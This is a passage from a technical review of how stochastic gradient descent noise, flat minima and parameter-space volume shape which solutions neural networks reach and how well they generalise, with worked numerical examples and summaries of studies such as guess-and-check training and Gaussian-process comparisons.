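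The drift lowers the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Blanc and colleagues proved that an exact solution attracts SGD with label noise only if it is a local minimum of this trace among the exact solutions. Their analysis covered about η^(−1.6) steps, too few for SGD to move far when η is small. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) joined many such stretches and proved that SGD reaches a near-stationary point of the loss plus a penalty. Li and colleagues then described the whole path in the limit of small η, for any kind of gradient noise. They separated the slow motion from the fast by tracking the point that gradient flow would reach from the current weights.

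The drift can change which function the network computes. Blanc and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on 12 points in the plane. The fitted curves varied greatly with the random start when there was no label noise, but were all close to simple piecewise linear curves when there was. In a separate run, the length of the curve settled at about 4.3 with label noise and 5.2 without.

Li and colleagues proved a similar benefit for the diagonal network with βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². If only κ of the d true coefficients are nonzero, SGD with label noise learns the coefficients from κ log d examples, up to a constant factor, no matter how large the starting weights are. Gradient descent from large weights needs a number of examples proportional to d. For κ = 10 and d = 1,000,000, κ log d is about 138.

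These theorems depend on noise that persists at zero training loss. Blanc and colleagues suggest that ordinary SGD may behave similarly on data that are hard to fit, because its gradients stay noisy for longer, but they do not prove this.

### Collapse onto saddles and smaller networks

Strong noise can make a saddle attractive. Suppose the label in the two-weight network is 4 or −2 with equal probability at each step. The mean label is 1, so the average loss still has its minima on xy = 1 and a saddle at the origin. With η = 0.3, gradient descent on the average loss moves away from the saddle, because each step near it multiplies x + y by about 1.3.

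Near the origin, an SGD step with label Y multiplies x + y by about 1 + 0.3Y and x − y by about 1 − 0.3Y:

| Label | Factor for x + y | Factor for x − y |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| −2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| One step of each | 0.88 | −0.32 |

Both quantities shrink in a typical run, so a run that comes close enough to the saddle will probably converge to it. The network then outputs zero for every input, although the average loss still slopes downwards on two sides of the saddle.

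Under SGD, a tanh unit whose weights are all zero stays at zero, and two units with identical weights stay identical, whichever batches SGD draws. A network with such units is equivalent to a smaller network. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) proved that SGD can be drawn towards these weight settings when the gradient noise is strong enough relative to the curvature of the loss, even where the settings include saddles. They call this attraction stochastic collapse, and they also found vanishing and duplicate units in trained image classifiers.

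Label noise can have a similar effect among exact solutions. For a two-layer tanh network of any width trained on one example, Blanc and colleagues prove that at every local minimum of the trace, all hidden units that contribute to the prediction have the same output and the same outgoing weight, each up to sign.

Collapse improves generalisation only if the smaller network can represent the true function. In the example with labels 4 and −2, the best constant product is 1, but collapse gives 0.

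### Do flat minima generalise better?

Large steps, small batches and label noise all lead to flatter minima. If flat minima also generalise better, this would help explain why SGD works so well. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima do generalise better, and in 2016 Keskar and colleagues reported that large-batch training led to sharper minima and worse test accuracy.

The escape experiments of Wu and colleagues support the same conclusion, but the effect is small. They trained a network on FashionMNIST with gradient descent, reaching 80.04% test accuracy. Switching to SGD with one example per batch made the weights leave that minimum and raised accuracy to 80.73%. With four examples per batch, accuracy rose to 80.40%.

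Dinh and colleagues (2017) showed that sharpness alone cannot determine how well a network generalises. Rescaling the weights of ReLU units can make a minimum as sharp as we like without changing the function the network computes, just as moving along the hyperbola does.

One reply is to measure sharpness in a way that rescaling does not affect, for example by changing each weight by a small percentage instead of a fixed amount. Changing x to x(1 + a) and y to y(1 + b) anywhere on the hyperbola raises the loss by about ½(a + b)², so every point is equally flat by this measure. Kwon and colleagues (2021) used this idea to define adaptive sharpness. Another reply is that training may rarely reach the artificially rescaled minima, so sharpness could still predict test accuracy among the networks people train in practice.

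Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) tested both replies by measuring adaptive sharpness in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and in fine-tuned image and language models. Overall, adaptive sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. It mostly correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, which improved generalisation in some cases and worsened it in others. In several experiments, sharper networks did better on data from outside the training distribution.

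Flatness can also favour the wrong function, and no rescaling argument is needed to see this. Take the diagonal network again, with the earlier training example (input (1, 2), target 5). At an exact fit, the sharpness is 4(u₁² + v₁²) + 16(u₂² + v₂²). For given coefficients, it is lowest when uᵢ or vᵢ is zero for each i, which gives 4|β₁| + 16|β₂|:

| Exact fit (β₁, β₂) | Training that leads to it | Lowest possible sharpness |
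|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Gradient flow from very large weights | 36 |
| (0, 2.5) | Gradient flow from very small weights | 40 |
| (5, 0) | Slow drift under label noise | 20 |

If the true coefficients are (5, 0), the flattest solution is correct. But if they are (0, 2.5), it predicts 5 for the input (1, 0), where the correct output is 0. The flattest solution also depends on the units. If we measured the first input in units that made it 3 instead of 1, the flattest solution would use only the second input.

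Sharpness-aware minimisation (Foret et al., 2020), a training method that seeks flat minima, often improves test accuracy, but Wen, Li and Ma (2023) proved that flatness cannot fully explain this. For some two-layer ReLU networks, every flattest solution generalises. For others, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, and methods that minimise sharpness can find them. In a third group, such bad solutions also exist, but these methods still find ones that generalise, so something other than sharpness must determine which solution they reach.

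## How does noise choose between separate basins?

Noise can also carry a run over a barrier, from one basin into another. The simplest model adds constant random noise to gradient flow. In each short time dt, the parameters move by −∇L(θ)dt plus a Gaussian kick with variance 2T dt in every direction, where T is the temperature. In the long run, the time spent near each θ follows the Gibbs distribution:

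p(θ) ∝ e^(−L(θ)/T)

This has the same form as the posterior for 1/T examples and a flat prior.

Suppose a one-dimensional loss has two equally deep wells, one with curvature 1 and the other with curvature 100. Near a minimum with curvature h, the Gibbs distribution is a bell curve of width √(T/h). The two bell curves have the same height, but the flatter well's curve is ten times as wide, so the run spends ten times as long there. In higher dimensions, the width ratios for each direction multiply. If one of two equally deep minima has 10% higher curvature in each of 100 directions, the run spends about 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 times as long near the flatter one.

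The run may take far too long to show these proportions. To change wells it must climb the barrier between them, and for a barrier of height ΔL, Kramers' formula gives the average waiting time as roughly

(2π/√(hk)) e^(ΔL/T)

where k is the downward curvature at the top of the barrier. With a barrier of 1 and T = 0.05, the exponential factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million. If k = 1, the run takes about 3 billion units of time to leave the flatter well and 300 million to leave the sharper one. Those times are in the ratio 10 to 1, as the Gibbs distribution requires, but a run of a million units will almost certainly end in the well where it started.

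Raising T to 0.1 cuts the exponential factor to about 22,000, but it also keeps the run further from the minimum. In d directions of curvature h, the average squared distance from the minimum is dT/h. With 1,000 directions of curvature 1, the typical distance grows from 7 to 10. *From Quantum Tunneling to Classical Optimization through Instantons* (2026) points out that starting with strong noise and reducing it later would avoid this trade-off, but that a good schedule is hard to design without knowing the landscape.

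### How SGD noise differs

If every component of the gradient had independent noise of variance σ², SGD with a small step size η would behave roughly like this model with T = ησ²/2. Larger steps and smaller batches would both raise the temperature.

Real batch noise depends on position and direction, because it comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples. It disappears where the model fits every example exactly. Huang and Deng describe the noise as extremely anisotropic, meaning much stronger in some directions than in others. It pushes the parameters out of sharp minima, where it is strong, and fades in flatter regions, where they can settle. Its distribution can also have heavy tails, which allow occasional long jumps.

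Batch noise cannot push the parameters in every direction either, because it is rank deficient, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*. In the earlier example with 1,000,000 parameters and 5,000 images, the noise at any given point lies in a space of at most 4,999 dimensions.

### The large-deviations theory

In *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) use large-deviations theory to work out what replaces the Gibbs distribution when the noise varies. This theory estimates the probabilities of rare events, such as a long run of random kicks that all push uphill.

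They start by giving every path a cost. For Gaussian noise of variance σ², a path θ(t) costs

S = ∫ ‖dθ/dt + ∇L‖² / (2σ²) dt

and for small η the probability that SGD stays close to this path is roughly e^(−S/η). A path that follows gradient flow has dθ/dt = −∇L and costs nothing. If σ² is constant, the cheapest way up to a pass is gradient flow in reverse, with dθ/dt = ∇L. Its cost is 2ΔL/σ², where ΔL is the height climbed.

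Next, they treat each connected group of stationary points as one location, and find the cheapest path from every group to every other. To get the energy Eᵢ of group i, choose one outgoing path for each of the other groups so that all the routes eventually lead to i. The energy is the lowest total cost of any such choice. Azizian and colleagues prove that, for small η, SGD spends time near each group in proportion to

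e^(−Eᵢ/η)

up to small errors in the exponent. For every group of saddles or maxima, some group of local minima has lower energy, so SGD spends exponentially more time near those minima.

If the noise is Gaussian with the same variance everywhere, Eᵢ is 2Lᵢ/σ² plus a constant, where Lᵢ is the loss of group i. This agrees with the Gibbs distribution, and the global minimum has the lowest energy. Unequal noise can change the order, as Malick (2026), in *The long-run behaviour of SGD on nonconvex functions*, illustrates with two wells. Here is a version with numbers, where the barrier between the wells has loss 1:

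| | Well A | Well B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the minimum | 0.2 | 0 |
| Noise variance in the well | 1 | 2 |
| Cost of leaving | 1.6 | 1 |
| Energy (cost of leaving the other well) | 1 | 1.6 |

With η = 0.05, SGD spends about e¹² ≈ 163,000 times as long near A, although B is the global minimum.

Azizian and colleagues also consider noise whose variance is proportional to both the loss and the curvature, which Mori and colleagues had proposed after measuring the noise in deep networks. In one dimension, with σ² now the constant of proportionality, the cost of climbing from loss L₀ to loss L₁ out of a well with curvature h is

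(2/(hσ²)) log(L₁/L₀)

Halving the curvature at the minimum doubles the effective barrier that SGD must cross to escape. Halving the loss at the minimum, L₀, from 0.001 to 0.0005 raises the effective barrier by only 10% when the actual barrier is at loss 1. Flatness therefore affects escape more than depth does. But if L₀ is zero, the effective barrier is infinite and SGD never leaves.

The theorem compares only exponents, so it does not capture moderate preferences such as the 10 to 1 ratio between the wells with curvatures 1 and 100, which have the same energy under constant noise. The theorem also requires some noise in every direction at every point. Batch noise does not meet this condition when there are fewer examples than parameters, or at any exact fit, so the theorem does not cover ordinary SGD on an overparameterised network. Malick lists momentum and Adam as open problems.

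Azizian and colleagues analyse SGD's individual steps, although a continuous random process would make the mathematics easier. The known guarantees that such a process stays close to SGD hold only over a fixed period, whereas the time needed to approach the long-run distribution grows exponentially as η shrinks.

### How long does it take to reach a global minimum?

The same approach also gives waiting times. In Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, the average number of steps before SGD first comes close to a global minimum is approximately

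e^(E/η)

where E depends on the landscape, the noise and the starting point.

The trap that is hardest to escape, among those a run might fall into, determines E, even if an easier route exists. Suppose three valleys lie in a row, and the run starts in the middle one, at loss 0.4. The global minimum, at loss 0, is on one side, beyond a ridge at loss 1. A trap at loss 0.2 is on the other side. With constant noise at T = 0.05, crossing directly to the global minimum would take on the order of e^(0.6/0.05) = e¹² ≈ 163,000 units of time. Because the run might fall into the trap first, the average time is about e^(0.8/0.05) = e¹⁶ ≈ 8.9 million units.

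The height of the ridge between the start and the trap hardly affects this average, because a lower ridge lets more runs fall in but also makes it easier for them to get out. If that ridge is at loss 1.1, only about 12% of runs fall into the trap before reaching the global minimum. Some fall in more than once, so the average is about 0.135 falls per run. Each fall adds roughly e¹⁸ ≈ 66 million units of time, so falls again add about 8.9 million to the average.

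Azizian and colleagues tested the prediction on a two-dimensional function with three minima, using 500 runs at each step size. The average number of steps grew exponentially with 1/η, at close to the predicted rate. The runs formed two clusters, roughly those that went straight to the global minimum and those that fell into the trap first.

If every local minimum is global, E is zero and the waiting time grows more slowly than exponentially. This may apply to some very wide networks. But the theorem concerns the time SGD takes to reach some global minimum. When the exact fits form a 950,000-dimensional set, that time gives little information about where in the set SGD arrives.

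### Noise on a set of minima that crosses itself

The large-deviations theory treats a connected set of minima as one location, so it does not predict where within the set SGD spends its time. On a smooth set, this depends partly on SGD's slow drift towards flatter points. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies sets that may cross themselves, for gradient flow with constant noise in the limit of small steps.

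Take the loss ½x²y², whose minima are the two axes, and start on the x-axis at x = 1. Noise keeps pushing y away from zero, and wherever y is nonzero the loss slopes down towards smaller |x|. Averaging over the fast jitter in y leaves a slow motion along the axis:

dx = −(1/x) dt + random kicks of variance 2 dt

The pull towards the crossing grows without limit as x approaches zero, so the run reaches the origin and stays there. One unit of time equals 1/η² steps of SGD with gradient noise of variance 2 in each component. According to this equation, half the runs that start at x = 1 reach the crossing within 0.36 units, which is about 360,000 steps for η = 0.001.

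For the loss x⁴y², the local learning coefficient is ½ on the x-axis and ¼ on the y-axis. A run that starts on the x-axis moves to the origin, gets trapped on the y-axis and then wanders along it forever.

In the general case, Larsson divides the set of minima into pieces whose points share a learning coefficient λ and multiplicity m, and derives an equation of motion for each piece. The equations suggest that a run moves through pieces of lower and lower λ, or of higher m when λ is equal. This is a possible answer to the commenter who knew of no mechanism that would draw SGD to the points where low-loss regions intersect. However, Larsson has not proved that the noisy runs converge to this limiting motion, or rigorously joined the pieces into one process. The result also assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions and that the loss is analytic, which excludes ReLU networks.

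Batch noise can behave very differently. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* presents Corlouer's experiments comparing SGD with the Bayesian posterior on losses of one or two parameters. The models multiply their input by a polynomial g(w) of the parameters, and the labels are noisy.

The gradient on each example is a multiple of ∇g. Suppose the correct value of g is zero. If g = w₁w₂, then ∇g at the point (1, 0) is (0, 1), so label noise pushes the parameters off the axis, and they can zigzag towards the point where the axes cross. If g = w₁²w₂², then ∇g is zero everywhere on the axes. A run that reaches an axis stops there because the gradient of every batch is zero, whereas constant noise would still move it.

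In one of Corlouer's two-parameter experiments, the loss had a line of minima along which it curved upwards in only one direction. SGD zigzagged to the most degenerate point, where the posterior also concentrates, although the distributions of SGD and the posterior differed along the way. In another experiment, the loss was flat to second order in both directions along the line. The posterior again concentrated around the most degenerate point as the amount of data grew, but SGD got stuck at points all along the line, even though no barrier blocked it.

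In models with one parameter, every run escaped from a sharp minimum to a degenerate one when the learning rate was high enough. No run escaped from one degenerate minimum to another during the simulation. The learning rate and the sharpness of the starting minimum affected escape much more than batch size did. Escape was faster when the barrier was higher, because in this family of losses a higher barrier also made the starting minimum sharper. These models are linear in the data and far smaller than neural networks, but they show that SGD need not follow the posterior even when its path is unobstructed.

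### Freezing

The landscape around a run changes during training, so SGD may stop moving between basins long before it reaches a long-run distribution. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, looked for when this movement stops.

In one experiment, a small network was trained on MNIST with SGD. Copies of the network from checkpoints along the run were then trained with full-batch gradient descent. Without batch noise, each copy descended into the nearby valley. Copies from later checkpoints reached flatter solutions with lower test loss.

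Yang and colleagues judged whether two copies had reached the same valley by comparing the test images that each got wrong. They divided the number of images both copies got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong, so two networks that each make 200 errors and share 150 of them have a similarity of 150/250 = 0.6. They define the freezing time as the earliest checkpoint after which all copies have highly similar errors. In most settings, freezing happened by the time the network first classified every training image correctly.

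They then varied the step size η from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size B from 10 to 500, running each setting 20 times from the same start. A higher η/B, which means stronger noise, delayed freezing, with time measured as η times the number of steps. It also led to flatter and more widely spread solutions.

Comparing errors shows which solutions compute similar functions, but not which share a basin, so slow movement within one connected set of solutions could also look like hopping between basins. Yang and colleagues found barriers on the straight lines between separate solutions, but a curved path might avoid them. Part of the measured flattening came from rescaling ReLU weights, which doesn't change the function.

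They explain the results with a model of two equally deep valleys, in which the noise is proportional to the curvature, so the sharper valley has a higher temperature. For example, if the curvatures are 1 and 2, the barrier is 1, and the temperature is 0.05 times the curvature, then the exponential factor in the escape time is e²⁰ for the flatter valley and e¹⁰ for the sharper one. Ignoring a factor close to 1, a run therefore stays about 22,000 times as long in the flatter valley. With constant noise, the ratio would be only √2.

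Doubling the noise changes the factors to e¹⁰ and e⁵, which reduces the ratio to about 150. In a fixed landscape, stronger noise therefore weakens the preference for flat valleys, which seems to contradict the experiments. In the model, however, both valleys flatten as training proceeds, the barrier between them grows, and the noise fades until hopping stops. Stronger noise keeps the run hopping until later, when the two valleys differ more in how hard they are to escape.

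According to Yang and colleagues' approximate formula, the later freezing matters more. If the sharper valley has γ times the curvature of the flatter one, the odds of ending in the flatter valley are proportional to the noise strength raised to the power (γ − 1)/2. For γ = 3, doubling the noise doubles the odds. Both valleys are stable throughout, so this preference is separate from the stability limit of 2/η.

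Test accuracy on MNIST varied little across noise levels, although the best of the 20 runs tended to be more accurate with stronger noise.

### Training without batch noise

If batch noise were essential for finding solutions that generalise, full-batch training should do worse however carefully we tune it. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested this with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Switching a standard SGD setup to full batches cut accuracy by about 20 points, but three further changes recovered it:

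| Training method | Updates | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| With gradient clipping as well | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| With a gradient penalty as well | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The longer training also used a different learning-rate schedule, and the final row a higher learning rate. Gradient clipping shortens any update whose gradient is too long, which keeps training stable. The penalty imitates a bias that earlier theory had found in SGD with finite steps. In its basic form, it adds to the loss

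(η/4) × the average of ‖∇L_B‖² over all batches B

where L_B is the loss on one batch.

These runs still used random data augmentation. To remove this randomness, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of each image in advance and trained on this fixed set. Only the initial weights were then random, and full-batch training reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images. Without any augmentation, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its default settings and 90.07% after tuning.

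Random noise is therefore not necessary for good accuracy on this task, and not every kind of noise helps. Adding simple random noise to the full-batch gradients gave 61.41% accuracy in one version and 79.25% in another, both far below SGD's accuracy.

However, the penalty reproduces part of the effect of batch noise. The average of ‖∇L_B‖² equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the batch gradients. For example, two batches with gradients 3 and −1 have a mean gradient of 1, a variance of 4 and an average square of 5. The penalty therefore steers training away from places where the batch gradients differ widely, which is where SGD would be noisiest. A preference for solutions where the examples have similar gradients could still explain SGD's accuracy, even though training can produce that preference without randomness.

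The experiment also leaves open whether noise affects which solution SGD reaches. Geiping and colleagues matched SGD's accuracy with full-batch training, but networks with nearly equal accuracy can still compute quite different functions, as the 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT did. Testing whether the two methods reach the same solutions would require comparing their networks' answers on individual inputs, including inputs unlike the training data.

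## Is the choice made by the optimiser or by the volume each solution fills?

Geiping and Goldblum, who had trained good networks without random batches, also worked with Chiang, Ni and others to train them without gradients. Their paper, *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023), proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more of the space than those that generalise badly. Any reasonable search would then usually end at a good solution, and gradients would only make the search faster. The bad solutions reached from deliberately bad starts would fill only a small part of the space.

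Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, describe a strong version of the view that volume decides, in which training samples from the Bayesian posterior. They think this is probably false for real networks. They find a weaker version more realistic, in which SGD can favour some points within a low-loss region, but its chance of ending in each region is proportional to that region's share of the prior.

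### Training by guessing

The most direct test is to repeatedly draw all of a network's weights at random and keep only the networks that label every training example correctly. Chiang and colleagues call this Guess & Check. The networks kept are exact samples from the posterior obtained by conditioning the random draw on every training label being right. In regression an exact fit has probability zero, so *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) accepts any network with a loss of at most 0.01.

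The number of random networks that must be tried to find one that fits the data rises very quickly with the amount of data. If a random network's labels were like coin tosses, it would fit 16 balanced binary labels once in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tries, and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion. Thirty images in ten classes would take about 10³⁰ tries. Real random networks' labels don't behave like coin tosses, and on a very small balanced set these networks can fit the labels even less often, because many of them give every input the same label.

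Guessing can still generalise. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, trace the explanation to two papers from 2024. Suppose that one random network in a million computes the true function. Guess-and-check then needs at most about a million guesses on average, however large the training set is. A function that is wrong on 2% of inputs fits all 1,000 random training examples with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, so the chance that guess-and-check accepts a function this bad or worse within a million guesses is below 0.2%. The argument requires the true function to fill a large enough share of the parameter space, but the number of parameters does not enter into it.

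Chiang and colleagues tried this on a version of LeNet, a small image classifier, with just over 10,000 parameters. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and used 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The guessed networks did much better than linear models and about as well as SGD.

However, this comparison with SGD holds only between networks with similar training loss, measured after rescaling each layer's weights to a standard size. Chiang and colleagues say that without this matching, SGD would do much better, because guessing mostly finds networks with higher loss. If SGD tends to reach low-loss solutions and those generalise better, matching on loss removes part of the bias the experiment was meant to measure.

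For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used other gradient-free methods, such as pattern search, which changes one weight at a time. The networks found this way also generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. But a step-by-step search does not sample solutions in proportion to their volume, and they acknowledge that these runs do not directly support the volume hypothesis. The same limitation applies to *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, an earlier paper that trained one image classifier with 11 gradient methods and 2 gradient-free ones, and found that all the resulting networks generalised far better than a linear model.

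### A better start for SGD

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison and found that SGD had started from unsuitable weights. They trained 2,000 LeNets with each method to tell 0 from 7 using 16 MNIST images. With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check stayed about the same.

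The scale of the starting weights affects SGD because large weights produce large outputs. Once the network classifies an image correctly by a margin of 20, the slope of the logistic loss is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so training practically stops, even if the decision boundary runs close to the image. The scale does not affect guess-and-check, because rescaling a ReLU layer does not change the labels.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, which already fitted every training image. SGD improved their test accuracy in almost all cases, and the final networks were as accurate as those trained from ordinary random starts. In this setting, the solutions SGD reaches take up only a small part of the volume that fits the data, contrary to the hypothesis.

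They then varied the size of the networks:

| Change | SGD | Guess-and-check | Chance that a random network fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider layers | More accurate | About the same | About the same |
| More layers | Same or less accurate | Less accurate | Lower |

They attribute the benefit of width to SGD, because random networks do not share it, and the harm from depth to the architecture, because both methods do worse in deeper networks. They claim only that depth was harmful with so little data, not that it is harmful in general.

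Chiang and colleagues reported that guess-and-check improves with width, whereas Peleg and Hein find that it gets worse with width at a given loss. The results differ because the two groups rescale the loss differently. Chiang and colleagues divide the output by the product of the layers' weight norms, where a norm is the square root of the sum of squared weights. The 10 × 10 identity matrix has norm 3.2 and the 100 × 100 identity has norm 10, although neither stretches any input. Networks of different widths in the same loss bin can therefore have quite different margins. Peleg and Hein instead divide by the steepest slope of the output that they find on the data. Peleg and Hein's main results use average accuracy, which avoids the issue.

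*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) reaches a different conclusion about depth. It proves that, for matrix factorisation, guess-and-check generalises worse as width grows and better as depth grows. So the effects of width and depth on random networks seem to depend on the model and the data.

### How often does SGD return each function?

SGD and random sampling could be equally accurate and still find different solutions, so *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared how often each method returns each function. Skalse, who made the argument about the parameter-function map, co-wrote the paper.

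The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They identified each trained network's function by its labels on 100 test images, which allows 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ functions. They ran SGD from a million random starts, stopped each run after the first pass in which the network classified every training image correctly, and counted how often each function appeared.

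Randomly drawn networks would almost never fit all 10,000 training labels, so the Bayesian estimate uses a Gaussian process instead. As a random network's layers become infinitely wide, its outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint normal distribution, and a formula gives the distribution of the test outputs given the training labels. The estimate is based on a million samples from that distribution.

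| | SGD | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| Average test error | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| Share of samples whose function the other method also found | 97.70% | 99.96% |

The same few dozen functions made up 90% of the samples from both methods, and their probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Only about one in 8 × 10²⁴ of the possible functions makes three errors or fewer on the test images, so both methods are very strongly biased towards accurate functions. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other optimisers and with image, text and radar data. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had earlier reported such agreement for Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all zeros and ones.

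The agreement has exceptions. With the Adam optimiser, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. Volume cannot explain these differences, because the volume of each function does not depend on batch size or learning rate.

A larger exception appeared when they randomised 20% of the training labels. The average error was 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process samples but only 24.3% of the SGD runs, so about three quarters of the SGD runs returned functions that never appeared in the Gaussian process samples. This bears on Skalse's question to Vaintrob about memorising solutions, since SGD returned inaccurate functions much more often than the Gaussian process did.

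Mingard and colleagues explain both results with the same informal argument. If one function fills many orders of magnitude more space than another, the set of starting points from which SGD reaches it is probably larger too. Randomising labels makes the volumes less unequal, so other influences on SGD become visible. They compare SGD to evolution, where a search tends to first reach the structures that random sampling produces most often. The argument is plausible, but it does not prove that the volume a function fills matches the volume of starting points that lead to it.

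### How the approximation could mislead

The Gaussian process describes an infinitely wide network with fixed features, not the networks that SGD trained. The trained networks were also wide, so the match may be closer than it would be for networks that learn features. Mingard and colleagues mention that Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found larger differences from SGD when they sampled finite-width networks.

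The Gaussian process in the MNIST comparison above also differs from guess-and-check in which solutions it accepts. It treats the labels as the numbers 1 and −1 and favours outputs near those values, whereas guess-and-check accepts any output with the right sign. Suppose that a random network's outputs on a training image and a similar test image are normal with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.8. Among networks with a positive training output, 80% also have a positive test output. Among those with a training output of 1, 91% do. Fitting numbers rules out the networks that barely get the training image right, so this kind of posterior can generalise better than guess-and-check, even without SGD. This may explain part of the disagreement with Peleg and Hein.

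With cross-entropy loss, Mingard and colleagues used a rule based only on correct labels, but it required a further approximation. They also computed probabilities only for functions the optimiser had already found, so they could not tell from these tests how much posterior weight lies on other functions.

Finally, the match involves fewer independent comparisons than the number of functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so the probability of a function is approximately a product of 100 probabilities, one per image. Two methods that tend to misclassify the same digits will then assign similar probabilities to millions of functions. A larger test set would be a stricter check, but doubling it roughly squares the number of samples needed.

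### A built-in preference for simple functions

If volume matters, simplicity may help explain why some functions have so much of it. As Pakman and colleagues summarise it, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) finds that the probability of a randomly drawn network computing a given function can fall roughly exponentially as the function's complexity rises. Pushing the networks towards a "chaotic" regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, weakens this preference for simple functions and harms generalisation.

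The strength of the preference for simple functions matters because there are many more complex functions than simple ones. About 2^k functions need k bits to describe. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−k), every level of complexity has the same total probability. If the probability falls only like 2^(−k/2), the total for each level grows like 2^(k/2), so functions of 100 bits are together 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as likely as those of 20 bits. A learner can therefore give each simple function more volume than each complex one and still almost always return a complex one.

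Pakman and colleagues argue that simplicity bias is a more basic idea than the claim that good solutions fill most of the volume. Which solutions generalise depends on the correct answers for new inputs, and the training set does not determine those answers. A preference for simple functions can therefore be a property of the architecture alone, but the volume claim also depends on the true function. Good solutions fill most of the volume when that function is simple.

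### Estimating the volume around a trained network

Guess-and-check cannot find a trained language model, but one can start from the trained weights and measure the volume of the region around them. Scherlis and Belrose choose random directions and move along each until the network's outputs reach a set KL divergence from the original outputs. They use these distances to compute the region's volume, weighted by the distribution of initial weights. The result estimates the probability that random initialisation would produce a network in that region.

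For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. This is nearly 12 decimal digits for each of its roughly 31 million parameters, whereas a standard 32-bit floating-point number holds about 7 significant digits. The trained weights must therefore lie far from typical starting weights, the estimate must be much too low, or both.

The method is known to underestimate volumes. The volume depends on the average of rⁿ, where r is the distance to the edge and n is the number of parameters. With only 1,000 parameters, a direction in which the edge is 10% further away counts 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁴¹ times as much. If one direction in a million is like that, such directions supply almost the whole volume, and a sample of a few hundred directions will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose found that the plain method's estimates were usually millions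 of orders of magnitude too small. They improved the method by sampling flatter directions more often, using information that optimisers such as Adam already store. The estimates are correct on average and cannot be negative, so a large overestimate is unlikely, and the higher of two estimates is generally the better one.

They report that networks that overfit have smaller regions around them than networks that generalise well, and that the region around a language model shrinks as it trains. Both findings fit the volume hypothesis but do not test its main claim, which would require measuring how often training reaches each region. The method also misses other parts of parameter space where networks compute the same function.

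*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) uses similar estimates to study the role of data. Minima found with large training sets have smaller volumes than those found with small training sets, yet they generalise better. This is compatible with the volume hypothesis if one compares solutions on the same loss landscape. A solution that fits 60 images may fill a large region, but adding 540 images raises the loss across most of that region. A solution that used to be smaller than the first can then be the largest one left.

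### Counting networks that fit up to 600 images

Peleg and Hein's result conflicts with *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), which used a simulation method from molecular dynamics on much larger training sets. In many of its models, the typical low-loss network generalised as well as carefully tuned SGD or better, although in one example this disappeared when the network was wide enough. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict, so they tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes.

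To make counting possible, they used networks whose weights are all 1 or −1, with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights. They sorted the networks into cells by the number of training and test images each gets right, and estimated how many networks each cell holds with the Wang–Landau algorithm:

1. Flip a few weights at random, usually three to nine.
2. Move to the new network with probability g(old cell)/g(new cell), or always if this ratio exceeds 1. Here g is the current estimate of a cell's size.
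3. Multiply g for the cell where the walk now stands by a factor greater than 1, which makes further visits less likely.
4. When the walk has visited all cells about equally often, make the factor smaller and repeat.

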